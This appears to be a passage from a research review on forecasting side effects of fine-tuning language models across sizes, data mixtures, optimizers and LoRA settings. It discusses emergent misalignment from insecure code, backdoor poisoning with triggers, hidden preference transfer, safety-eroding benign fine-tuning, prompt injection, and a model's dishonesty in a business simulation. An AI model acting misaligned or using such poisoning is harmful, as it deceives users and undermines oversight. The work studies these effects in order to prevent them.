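"A different model" can mean a different size, a different family, or the same base model with different post-training (everything a developer does after pretraining to turn a base model into an assistant). Real cases usually combine these changes. For example, moving from Llama-3.2-3B to DeepSeek-V3.1 changes all three, so if a forecast failed, it would be unclear which change was responsible.

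The effect of post-training is the easiest to isolate, because some developers publish a model both before and after it. DeepSeek-V3.1 and its base version have the same size and pretraining, but insecure code had about twice the effect on the assistant (an average gap of 3.74 points) as on the base model (1.82 points). The order was reversed for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, where the base model became misaligned with one of two seeds and the assistant with neither. Post-training therefore seems to matter, but two pairs of models with two seeds each are too few to show whether it strengthens or weakens the effect.

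Labelling a model "base" or "assistant" would record this difference but not predict its effect. The rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning might be a better predictor. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with higher initial alignment scores had larger drops in those scores when trained on insecure code, with a correlation of −0.60 that remained after they controlled for model size. They acknowledge that this may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

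Hidden states may be a more informative way to describe a model's earlier training. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) found that a model's hidden states on the test prompts before narrow fine-tuning can predict how aligned its answers to those prompts will be afterwards. This works with hidden states from either the pretrained or the assistant version. But predicting which prompts one model will answer badly is easier than predicting which of two models will become worse.

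The obvious descriptor of size is the logarithm of the number of parameters, provided everyone counts either all of them or only those in use. Loss on a fixed text is an alternative, since models with the same pretraining loss tend to perform similarly even if their sizes differ. But Lourie, Hu and Cho found that changing the text can reverse which pretraining data appears better for a task.

A model's family is harder to describe. A developer can tell from a name such as "Qwen" that a family is new, but not how much it differs from familiar ones. Even detailed records can be wrong. Tang and colleagues found that some published versions of Pythia had the same starting weights when they were supposed to have different ones, and had to train their own.

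It may be more useful to measure how the target model responds to training. In one part of their study, Tang and colleagues took versions of the same model from different stages of pretraining and trained each on numbers from the others. They could describe the transfer from teacher i to student j approximately as

T(i, j) ≈ aᵢ · bⱼ,

where a is how well a version passes on a preference and b is how readily it acquires one. With a correction for how close the two stages are, this explained 90 to 97% of the variation in held-out pairs. If ordinary datasets and target models behaved in a similar way, a developer could train a new model on a few datasets with known effects, estimate its b, and adjust every later forecast. This is speculative, because the evidence comes from very small models and animal preferences, and b also varied somewhat with the preference.

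The descriptors, and what is known about each change, are as follows:

| Change | Evidence on side effects | Descriptor | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 82% of effects found at 1.7 billion parameters appeared in the same family at 14 billion; insecure code had its most consistent effects above 200 billion | Number of parameters, or loss on a fixed text | Ways of counting differ, and loss depends on the text |
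| Family | Over 90% of effects passed from Qwen to small Llama models; preferences in number sequences mostly did not pass between families | Family name, or response to datasets with known effects | A name gives no distance, and the response requires training runs |
| Post-training | Insecure code affected the DeepSeek assistant more than its base model, and the Qwen3 assistant less | Type of post-training, rate of the behaviour before fine-tuning, hidden states | The few comparisons disagree |

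### Frontier models

The largest model in the DSSE-1 transfer test had 14 billion parameters, and DeepSeek-V3.1 is 48 times larger. Leading companies rarely publish the sizes of their models, but those models presumably also have far more than 14 billion parameters. The test therefore supports a forecast that a side effect seen in Qwen3-1.7B will probably appear in a Qwen or Llama model of up to 14 billion parameters. It is reasonable to expect many of the effects to appear in a frontier model too, but there is no measured rate, and the 72% should not be used as one.

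Other evidence only partly fills the gap. Chen and colleagues' forecaster lost little accuracy on stronger models, but it receives almost no information about the model itself. The self-prediction results, at 0.5 and 4 billion parameters, are too few to show a trend with size.

The missing transfer rate would not be hard to measure. The DSSE-1 datasets have only about 150 examples each, so training even a very large model on one of them takes few steps. A company could estimate the transfer rate for the datasets that all three auditors missed to within about ten percentage points by training its model on 100 of them, chosen at random. It should also train the model on random ordinary data for comparison, so that it doesn't mistake the general effects of fine-tuning for transfer.

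## Combining datasets in new proportions

Developers rarely fine-tune an assistant on a single dataset. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained its open assistant, Tülu 3, on a mix of about 940,000 prompts from many collections. Researchers have mostly used one dataset at a time to test methods that predict the effects of fine-tuning before it starts, so a developer who wants a prediction for a mix usually has to work it out from the individual datasets.

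### Adding up the parts

The simplest approach is to assume additivity, which means that the effect of a mix is the weighted sum of the effects of its parts:

Δ(mix) = w₁Δ₁ + w₂Δ₂ + … + wₖΔₖ.

Here wᵢ is the share of examples from dataset i, and Δᵢ is the change in the behaviour rate after training on dataset i alone. Anyone who uses projection difference on a mix also assumes that effects add in this way. A mix's projection difference is exactly the weighted average of its parts', so the forecast is additive if the trait rises linearly with ΔP. Manipulating Data Features also averages over the whole dataset, and Wang and colleagues have not tested it on mixtures.

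There is some theory behind additivity. According to *Optimizing Pre-Training Data Mixtures with Mixtures of Data Expert Models* (2025), a sufficiently flexible model, fully trained on a mix, gives each response roughly the weighted average of its frequencies in the separate datasets. This holds if all the datasets contain the same kinds of prompts. If they don't, Bayes' rule gives dataset i a different weight for each prompt x,

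qᵢ(x) = wᵢDᵢ(x) / Σⱼ wⱼDⱼ(x),

where Dᵢ(x) is how common the prompt is in dataset i. If a certain kind of prompt appears in only one dataset, that dataset has a weight of 1 for those prompts, however small its share of the mix. But these results only describe prompts like those in the training data. Side effects appear on other prompts, where the theory gives no reason to expect additivity.

A threshold is the most dangerous way for additivity to fail. Suppose that training on flawed data alone raises the rate of misaligned answers by 40 percentage points, that clean data has no effect, and that the flaw has no effect in a mix until its share passes some point between 10% and 25%. A company has tested shares of 0, 5 and 10%, and fits a straight line to the results:

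| Share of flawed data | Additive forecast (points) | Company's fitted line | Actual rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 10 | 0 | 30 |

The company's line fits its data perfectly, and neither leave-one-out tests nor ensemble disagreement would suggest that 25% will be different. The only warning is that, with four runs at each tested share, a 25% share has a leverage of about 2.1, far above the warning value of 0.5.

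Even that warning disappears if the company adds four runs on purely flawed data. The average tested share is then about 29%, so 25% is close to the average and has a leverage of only 0.06. The new line predicts a rise of 8 points, but the actual rise is 30. Although 25% is now inside the tested range, the company has tested no shares between 10% and 100%.

### When a new mix is interpolation

A planned mix can differ from the tested ones in its proportions, components, or training order. Only a change in proportions can count as interpolation, and only if someone has tested similar proportions. If the company had tested 10% and 25%, a forecast for 17% would be interpolation. But the effect jumps by 30 points between those two shares, so the company should treat any effect from 0 to 30 points as possible at 17%.

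Testing nearby proportions quickly becomes impractical as the number of datasets grows. In steps of 10%, two datasets can be mixed in 11 ways and seven datasets in 8,008. A developer with many datasets therefore has to rely on some assumption about how they combine.

Predicting the effect of a new component always requires extrapolation, since its share was zero in every past run. Expecting 1% of new data to have little effect again assumes that effects are additive. A new order of training is harder to notice, because the shares, and any domain score based on them, are the same whichever dataset comes first.

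### Data mixing laws

Researchers have studied proportions much more thoroughly in pretraining, where they want to know which mix gives the lowest loss. In *Data Mixing Laws* (2024), Jiasheng Ye and others (not the Ye of DSSE-1) trained small models on different mixes and fitted the loss on each kind of text with

Lᵢ(w) = cᵢ + kᵢ·exp(tᵢ₁w₁ + … + tᵢₖwₖ),

where the c, k and t are constants. They then used such fits to choose a mix for a larger model. *Chameleon* (2025) puts the cost of the method at 20 mixes and four sizes of small model. The law is not additive, because the weighted sum is inside an exponential, but it is smooth. When someone shifts the balance between two datasets, the predicted loss on any one kind of text either always rises or always falls, and it never jumps.

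Later laws have improved on this one. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) compared five ways of choosing a mix in four experimental settings. In all four, models trained on the mixes chosen with its own law predicted held-out text best. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026) notes that the 2024 law needs additional data to extrapolate to larger models. It proposes a law that accounts for model size and tests the resulting mixes on models with up to 55 billion parameters, where they scored better than mixes from earlier methods. These results are good evidence that loss depends on proportions in a regular way, at least for mixes of large, ordinary text collections.

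The laws are less reliable than these results suggest. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that existing methods for choosing a mix all rely on some mixing law and often set its constants inaccurately, which helps explain why they perform inconsistently. *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining* (2026) explains that several methods, including the widely used RegMix, also depend on the ranking of mixes staying much the same as models grow. A mix that is best for one endpoint may not be best for another. *Chameleon* compared its mix with one that Jiasheng Ye's team had optimised for a different text collection, and Ye's mix did better on scientific papers and code but worse on books and web pages.

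A linear fit did much worse in a test on fine-tuning. In *A helps B while B hurts A* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on mixes of 6,000 examples drawn from up to seven sources. They predicted how accuracy on reasoning tasks would change if they replaced an equal mix of all seven sources with a selected mix of fewer, and recorded their predictions before training the 54 test runs. The two mixes differed in eight cases. The linear fit predicted a loss in all eight, but accuracy rose in six, by as much as 13.8 percentage points. In the earlier runs, accuracy had risen on average with the number of sources, so the fit predicted that any mix of fewer sources would do worse. A quadratic fit, which allows for curvature, still predicted a loss in seven of the eight cases.

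### Phase transitions

Smooth laws can also fail in pretraining. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on ordinary web text mixed with biographies of invented people, then counted how many facts, such as birth dates, each model could complete. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost none of these facts when biographies made up between 10% and 25% of the mix, and improved steadily only above 30%. A model with 410 million parameters, which had four times as many biographies to learn, had near-zero accuracy up to a share of 30% but reached 80% accuracy at a share of 40%.

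More training barely helped below the threshold. With a 20% share, the smaller model trained on each biography about 3,000 times and still remembered almost none of them. The researchers also fitted a curve to the number of training steps needed above the threshold, at shares of 30% or more. At 25%, the model needed more than 2.9 times as many steps as the curve predicted. The jump also appears in the loss, so it isn't just a result of scoring each fact as right or wrong.

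Gu and colleagues explain the jump by limited capacity. A model can store only so much, and training favours whatever lowers the total loss most. Suppose that using one more unit of capacity for biographies lowers the loss on them by g, and that the loss on web text falls with the model's capacity M as A·M^(−α), plus a constant. In a simplified form of their argument, a model starts to learn the biographies only when

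r·g > (1 − r)·αA·M^(−α−1),

where r is the share of biographies. Just below this point the capacity is better spent on web text, and just above it the biographies win. The right-hand side shrinks as M grows, so larger models have a lower threshold. A developer could therefore test a 20% share on a small model, see no effect, and get a large one in a bigger model.

The same formula makes the threshold somewhat predictable. Gu and colleagues found that it follows a power law in model size, both for the invented biographies and for facts from Wikipedia. Someone who has located the threshold in several small models can therefore estimate it for a larger one, but results from below the threshold alone are not enough.

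These experiments are about memorising facts in pretraining. Learning hundreds of thousands of biographies uses much of a small model's capacity, whereas becoming more sycophantic presumably uses very little. A threshold in behaviour after fine-tuning would therefore probably need another explanation, and its location might not depend on model size in the same way.

### Number or share of flawed examples

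Suppose 100 flawed examples in a dataset of 1,000 make a model dishonest. In a dataset of 100,000, 100 flawed examples will have about the same effect if their number matters, but almost none if their share matters, because they are only 0.1% of the data. Most experiments can't distinguish these possibilities because they keep the size of the dataset fixed, so the number and the share rise together. The injected datasets in AlignmentForecastBench, for example, all have about 1,000 examples.

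*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) separated the number of malicious examples from their share of the training data. It studied attacks that use such examples to make a model misbehave when it sees a particular trigger. Nearly the same number was enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, although the largest trained on 20 times as much clean data. The number also mattered more than the share in fine-tuning. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that the effect of a given share of bad pretraining data changes with the size of the model and how far training has progressed, so the share alone doesn't determine the effect either.

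Studies of fine-tuning on wrong answers usually report the share of the data that is wrong. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that whether broad misalignment appears depends on this share. In *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025), GPT-4o's technical performance and safety both dropped sharply when only 10% of the data was incorrect, and became much worse as the share rose past 10 to 25%. This gives developers little reason to assume that some level of incorrect data is safe, since even the lowest share mentioned was harmful.

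The weights qᵢ(x) might explain how these findings fit together. A trigger appears only in the malicious examples, so clean data doesn't show the model another way to respond to it, and adding more clean data changes little. Wrong and right medical answers do compete, because they respond to the same kind of question, so the share of wrong answers should matter more. If so, the effect depends on the share of flawed examples among similar prompts, which could be close to 100% even when they are a tiny part of the whole mix. Nobody seems to have tested this directly by varying the number and share of flawed examples separately for both kinds of data.

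### Two cases from real post-training

In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) give examples from ordinary data with no attacker. They call post-training "chunky" because developers assemble it from separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour, and the model also learns accidental differences between the datasets. They searched Tülu 3 for odd behaviour and traced what they found to the model's published training data. Only 220 of the 940,000 prompts (about 0.02%) teach the model that Ai2 made it, but it sometimes says that Ai2 made other companies' models too.

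Another small chunk of the data taught the model to deny true facts. It has about 250 examples that correct a false premise in a question, such as one asking when James Watt invented the airplane. After training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues retrained models with different numbers of these examples and of similar questions about true inventions. Removing false-premise examples or adding questions about true inventions made the model deny fewer true facts. This fits the idea that the share of false-premise examples among similar prompts matters, since a few well-chosen examples could offset the problem in a very large mix.

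Additivity fails more clearly in a maths example. In one of Tülu 3's maths datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, a notation for typesetting formulas, compared with 0.07% in the other maths datasets. Many of the answers in that dataset also use the Python tool SymPy. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to ordinary maths problems without changing their meaning, the model used SymPy 50% more often. Its accuracy fell because it had no access to the tool and made up the output. LaTeX is a cue for SymPy partly because the other maths datasets rarely contain it. If they had included LaTeX prompts with answers that didn't use SymPy, the association would presumably have been weaker. The dataset's effect therefore depends on the rest of the mix, and no fixed Δᵢ can describe it.

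Murray and colleagues also report a less convincing interaction. The 250 examples belong to a dataset of about 11,000 prompts that teaches the model to push back against users. Leaving out that dataset lowered the background rate at which the model denied true facts. They take this as a sign that the datasets interact, but the rate would also fall if the datasets' effects simply added together. An interaction would mean that the effect of each invention example depended on whether the rest of the dataset was present.

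The same sort of failure occurs in leading models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 replied, "No, 5+8=13 is incorrect. The correct answer is 5+8=13." Anthropic doesn't publish its training data, so outsiders can't trace the cause.

Removing a component of a model's training can remove its benefits along with its harms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports that the previous version, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, meaning other AI systems that try to cheat the model. Anthropic found that this training contributed to dishonesty and left it out of Opus 4.8. In a simulation where the model runs a vending business, Opus 4.8 no longer showed the same misbehaviour, but it earned less because scammers fooled it more often and it negotiated worse deals.

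Opus 4.8 was also more vulnerable than Opus 4.7 to prompt injection, where someone hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Zvi Mowshowitz suspects that removing the training against adversarial agents caused this. That is plausible, but much else may have changed between the two versions, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of one component.

This case would have been hard to forecast. Anthropic doesn't say how large the business component was or what else was in the mix. It also describes "training" rather than a dataset, so the component may have been reinforcement learning, which has no fixed responses for a forecaster to read. Even a perfect forecast for the business training alone might not have applied to Opus 4.7, which learned from that training together with everything else.

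### Misbehaviour that standard tests miss

Mixing in good data can also hide a problem from the test. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixes of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat answers, with three seeds for most mixes. They asked the eight standard questions about unrelated matters in two ways. In one, the model received only the question. In the other, an added instruction told it to write its answer as a Python string, which resembles the coding data. These are the rates of misaligned answers:

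| Model | Insecure code in the mix | Question alone | With the coding instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Additivity fails in opposite directions in the two tests. In the original experiment, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers to these questions about 20% of the time, so an additive forecast for the 90% mix would be about 18%. The actual rate without the instruction was below 0.4%. With the instruction, an additive forecast would give the 90% mix 4.5 times as much misalignment as the 20% mix, but the two rates were almost the same. Even the mix with only 5% insecure code produced some misalignment with the instruction.

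On the standard questions, the threshold for insecure code diluted with chat is therefore somewhere above 90%, while *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* reports harm from 10% of incorrect data in the same model. These results are compatible because the datasets and tests differ, but they mean that a threshold measured for one combination of flaw, clean data and test is a poor guide to the threshold for another.

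In another experiment, the good and bad data had the same form. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and all the other dishes were safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none when the user mentioned a road trip. The fine-tuned model also did as well as the original model on a truthfulness test, so a developer who ran both standard tests would have found nothing wrong.

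A predictor that forecast no change for these mixes would count as correct on the standard questions, even though those questions miss the problem. Developers know what they put into the mix, so they can reduce this risk by writing test questions that resemble each part of it, such as coding questions for the code and cooking questions for the recipes. These questions can't cover every possible cue.

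Averages over questions can hide changes too. With the coding instruction, GPT-4o's average misalignment rate rose steadily with the share of insecure code. On some single questions, however, misalignment peaked at an intermediate share and then fell, or appeared suddenly above a threshold. The researchers trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the trough didn't overlap, so the rise and fall probably isn't noise. Two mixes with the same average may therefore produce misaligned answers on different questions. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* similarly argues that two models with the same misalignment rate can be misaligned in entirely different ways.

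### The order of training

Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code first and chat answers afterwards. After 10,000 chat answers, GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, and with the coding instruction only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. The 6,000 examples of insecure code made up 37.5% of all the data. In the experiment that mixed the two kinds of data, the same share would have produced a rate between 22% and 25%. This comparison between separate experiments is rough, but small differences in their design are unlikely to explain a gap of more than fiftyfold. Training on the good data last seems to remove far more of the misalignment than mixing it in.

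Training on harmless examples after the insecure code may not remove all of the misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that 200 such examples suppressed it completely, but Dubiński and colleagues used 50 times as many and still detected some because they tested with a cue from the coding data.

Order can also matter when none of the data is harmful. In a small pilot study, *DynamixSFT* (2025) divided a collection of instructions into three equal groups by how improbable the text was under another model. It then trained a 1-billion-parameter model on the groups in different orders, and overall performance followed different trends. A forecast for a mix should therefore state the order of training. A developer who plans to train in stages should look for a predictor tested on staged training, but none of the four main predictors has been.

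## Changing the optimizer or the training recipe

Fine-tuning the same model on the same examples in the same order can produce models that behave differently if the optimizers differ. The data determine the gradient, which shows how the loss would change with each weight, but each optimizer converts the gradient into weight changes in its own way. Projection difference gives the same forecast whichever optimizer is used, and Chen and colleagues tested it with only one recipe per target model.

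### One step under two optimizers

Let θ be the model's weights, g the gradient of the training loss and η the learning rate. Plain gradient descent subtracts ηg from the weights. Other optimizers rescale the gradient first, so the new weights are θ − ηPg, where P is a matrix that describes the rescaling. Now let f be a behaviour score, such as the average log-probability of misaligned answers to a set of test prompts, and let ∇f be its gradient. For a small step, the score changes by about

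Δf ≈ −η ∇f′Pg.

The data enter this formula through g, the behaviour through ∇f, and the optimizer through P. Because P comes between g and ∇f, a different optimizer can change the size of the effect and even its sign.

Adam, the usual optimizer for language models (mostly in a variant called AdamW), keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first by the square root of the second. At the first step, each average reflects only one gradient, g, so the result is close to g/|g|, which is +1 or −1. Every weight therefore moves by about the same distance, whatever the size of its gradient. A step that uses only the signs of the gradient roughly approximates Adam's first step, but is a worse approximation of later steps.

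Suppose a model has two weights, with g = (1, −0.1) and ∇f = (−1, −3). For gradient descent, Pg = g, so ∇f′Pg = −1 + 0.3 = −0.7. For the sign-based step, Pg = (1, −1), so ∇f′Pg = −1 + 3 = 2.

| Optimizer | Change in the weights | Fall in training loss | Change in behaviour score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (−η, +0.1η) | 1.01η | +0.7η |
| Sign-based step | (−η, +η) | 1.10η | −2η |

The second weight hardly affects the fit to the training data but strongly affects the behaviour. Gradient descent barely moves it, while the sign-based step moves it as far as it moves the first weight. The two steps improve the training loss by nearly the same amount but push the behaviour in opposite directions. A predictor that doesn't take the optimizer as an input must give the same forecast for both steps, so it will be wrong by at least 1.35η for one of them.

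Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) also changes P. At the start of training, A is usually random and B is zero. If G is the gradient for the full matrix W, one step of gradient descent on B changes W by −η(α/r)²GA′A. Full fine-tuning would change it by −ηG. The extra factor A′A removes all but r directions, and the random seed determines which ones remain.

### Influence functions and gradient matching

An influence function estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example were left out or counted more heavily. The classical version assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss. Newer methods follow the training run and add up terms like ∇f′Pg for each example. Gradient matching is simpler and favours examples whose gradients point the same way as the gradient of a target behaviour, usually by computing ∇f′g without P. In the example above, gradient matching would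 predict a rise under both optimizers.

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, measured how much this omission matters. They removed an example from one training step, completed the run, and recorded how the loss on a test example changed. They then compared these true effects with two estimates, one derived for stochastic gradient descent (SGD, which is gradient descent on small batches) and one derived for AdamW. These are the rank correlations for Llama 3.2-1B, which they fine-tuned with AdamW on a set of ordinary instructions:

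| Learning rate | Estimate for SGD | Estimate for AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |

Using the right optimizer roughly doubles the correlation, but a higher learning rate reduces it by even more. All three learning rates are low compared with, for example, the 2 × 10⁻⁵ that *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026) uses for full fine-tuning. If the correlation keeps falling as the learning rate rises, even the AdamW estimate would predict poorly at that rate.

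In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each training example contributed to a model's performance by retraining on random subsets, once with SGD and once with Adam. The correlation between the two sets of values was 0.06, so an example's value under one optimizer barely predicted its value under the other. Some of the disagreement is probably noise, because estimates from random subsets are imprecise. The paper is also inconsistent about how well a shortcut designed for SGD works under Adam, giving a correlation of 0.11 in one place and 0.74 in another.

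Correcting for Adam before training is difficult. According to *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for these methods, the correction needs the optimizer's running averages at the step where the example was used, and these exist only during training. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) avoids this problem by training a model once and then repeating the entire run. Someone who wants a forecast before training could assume a sign-based first step or collect the averages from a short trial run. The trial run is probably worth the extra compute, since *OptiSelect* (2026) notes that an earlier method, LESS, consistently selected better instruction data when it accounted for Adam's rescaling.

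Adam also makes it harder to add up the effects of examples. Under gradient descent, the first-order effect of a batch is the average of its examples' effects. Adam's rescaling depends on the whole batch, so an example's effect can change with the other examples in the batch. This is another reason to doubt additive forecasts for mixtures.

Even with the right P, a gradient can fail to predict much of what training does. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) studies how fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples makes models comply with harmful requests. The researchers looked for examples whose gradients conflict with the model's safety training. In one case, avoiding the examples with the most conflict reduced the share of successful attacks from 83.0% to 54.2%. But even the sets with the least conflict left it above 52%. The gradient's direction therefore affects how much safety a model loses,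 but a developer can't assume that data with little conflict are safe.

### After many steps

Over a whole run, the change in behaviour is roughly the sum of the changes at each step:

f(θ_T) − f(θ₀) ≈ −Σ η_t ∇f(θ_t)′P_t g_t.

Each term depends on the weights at its step, but before training we know only θ₀. If we use the first term for all T steps, we assume the gradients and the rescaling stay the same. Each step also adds a small error from ignoring curvature. Deng and colleagues found that the error in influence estimates grows with the learning rate and the number of steps remaining.

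The early steps of training on insecure code can be misleading. Schreiber and Goldstein saved their models every few steps during runs of about 40 steps. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 but showed no significant misalignment. Misalignment then rose sharply. Across the seven runs that ended in misalignment, models had learned an average of 93% of the task by the last checkpoint before misalignment became detectable. A smaller effect may have existed earlier without reaching significance. Still, someone who extrapolated from the first few steps would probably have predicted little misalignment.

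The delay before misalignment appears depends on the data. When Schreiber and Goldstein used reckless medical advice, misalignment appeared after models had learned about 39% of the task on average, and no model could learn 90% of the task without becoming misaligned. A short probe such as TuneAhead's might therefore detect the danger in medical advice but miss it in insecure code.

Two optimizers can also fit the data perfectly and still finish with different models. Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026), in *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, prove this for a simple linear model that has to satisfy Wx = y. They compare sign-based descent with a simplified form of Muon, a newer optimizer that gives a weight matrix's update roughly equal strength in every direction it covers. Starting from W = 0 with suitably shrinking steps, they reach

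W_sign = y·sign(x)′/‖x‖₁ and W_Muon = y·x′/‖x‖₂².

A linear model trained on the single example x = (3, 1), y = 1 ends at W = (0.25, 0.25) with sign-based descent and at W = (0.3, 0.1) with Muon. Both fit the training example exactly, but for a new input of (0, 1), the first gives 0.25 and the second gives 0.1. The training data don't determine this output, so it depends on the optimizer. Side effects of fine-tuning are also outputs for inputs that the training data don't cover, so they can depend on the optimizer too.

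Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This*, argue that the choice of optimizer generally affects what kind of solution a neural network learns. For example, *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports that on benchmarks with misleading shortcuts in the data, networks trained with SGD tended to rely on the simpler features, while those trained with Adam learned a richer set and were often more accurate.

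### Comparisons of optimizers

In large language models, changing the optimizer seems to matter less than theory might suggest, at least for useful skills. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models with seven blends of AdamW and Muon, then fine-tuned each model with each of the seven blends, using three seeds per combination. Using more Muon in fine-tuning raised the average benchmark score, by about 1.6 points from the smallest share of Muon to the largest. Matching the fine-tuning optimizer to the pretraining one usually made no more difference than changing the seed. In continued pretraining, an apparent penalty for switching optimizers disappeared once the researchers tuned the learning rate for each combination.

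Qu and colleagues found a larger difference on Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with Adam. After full fine-tuning on maths problems, the model solved 61.7% of school maths questions in a test with Adam and 57.4% with Muon. With LoRA, it scored about 59.6% with either optimizer. But when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on a broad mix of instructions, Muon did slightly better on the same test, with 52.3% against 50.4%. Both teams tuned the learning rate and used three seeds. The better optimizer therefore seems to depend on the data, so a predictor can't just add a fixed correction for Muon.

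Optimizers differ more in how much they make a model forget than in how well it learns the new task. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, found that GPT-2 forgot less of its pretraining when they fine-tuned it with the optimizer used in pretraining. SGD learned the new tasks reasonably well but caused much more forgetting for the same gain. Zhao and colleagues also found less forgetting with matched optimizers, though matching didn't improve the final scores. A model can also forget its safety training, so changing the optimizer might well affect that too, but these studies measured forgetting by the loss on pretraining text.

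Research on subliminal learning includes some of the few direct tests of whether the optimizer affects a side effect. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* reports that one group argued hidden preferences pass on only with an adaptive optimizer such as Adam, while two others found that plain SGD works. In its own experiments, SGD passed on the preference once there was enough data, so a team that had tried SGD only on a small dataset could have concluded that it was safe.

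No one seems to have run a comparable test for emergent misalignment. A useful one would train the same model on insecure code separately with AdamW, Muon and SGD, stop each run at the same loss, and compare the resulting models' answers to unrelated questions.

### Full and low-rank fine-tuning

LoRA rank has the largest effect on a behaviour of any recipe change. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* trained student models on 25,800 number sequences from a teacher model that favours cats. The student named the cat as its favourite animal 3% of the time after full fine-tuning, which amounts to no effect, and 87% of the time when trained with a rank-1 adapter.

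The earlier *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had instead found that the effect was strongest at middle ranks, weak at very low and very high ones, and absent with full fine-tuning. But low ranks need higher learning rates, and when the later study tuned the learning rate for each rank, the effect fell steadily from rank 1 to rank 256. A predictor based on the earlier results would have rated rank 1 as fairly safe.

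The gap between 3% and 87% probably overstates what a developer would see. For each student, the researchers chose the learning rate that produced the strongest preference while keeping its answers coherent. A developer would normally choose the rate that gives the lowest loss on held-out data.

The effect also isn't only an artifact of LoRA. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) found it at ranks 64 and 256 in a model that handles both images and text. Training raised the probability of the preferred answer, and this increase shrank little at those ranks. Fully fine-tuned students also generated more cats than the original model. Full fine-tuning may simply need more data, since *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that it required orders of magnitude more than a rank-2 adapter.

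That study attributes the pattern to regularization, meaning anything that limits how freely training can change a model. Adding a penalty on large weights made a rank-256 adapter pick up the preference about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 one. This is surprising because developers often use such limits to prevent side effects. The same paper cites earlier work in which a penalty for moving away from the original model confined misalignment to the training topic. A recipe change that reduces one side effect may therefore increase another, so a predictor has to estimate the effect of rank separately for each endpoint.

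Nief and colleagues also found a strong effect from the wording of the system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of each conversation), which developers might not think to record. They trained students on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using a rank-8 adapter. When they trained and tested a student with a prompt that identified the model as Qwen, made by Alibaba Cloud, 20.8% of its answers mentioned wolves. With a prompt that identified the model as ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, the figure was 97.9%. When they tested the "ChatGPT" student with the Qwen prompt, the rate was 0.9%.

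### Learning rate, steps and unique examples

A higher learning rate generally makes side effects stronger. *Benign Samples Matter! Fine-tuning On Outlier Benign Samples Severely Breaks Safety* (2025) fine-tuned models on harmless examples selected for their tendency to weaken safety. Harmfulness rose once the learning rate exceeded 5 × 10⁻⁵, then levelled off. A straight line fitted to results below that rate would therefore underestimate harmfulness at higher rates, and fitting it to the rise instead would overestimate harmfulness on the plateau. Harmfulness also tended to be highest with batches of 10 to 20 examples.

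GPT-4o lost most of its misalignment at 3% of the default learning rate but kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. Schreiber and Goldstein tried only one reduced rate, so this doesn't show whether misalignment declines gradually or disappears below some threshold.

The number of passes through the data isn't enough to describe a training run. Doubling either the passes or the number of examples doubles the training steps, but the two changes can have different effects. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, more unique number sequences strengthened the hidden preference, while repeating a small set did not have the same effect. Developers should therefore record the number of unique examples and the number of training steps separately.

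### When the model writes its own training answers

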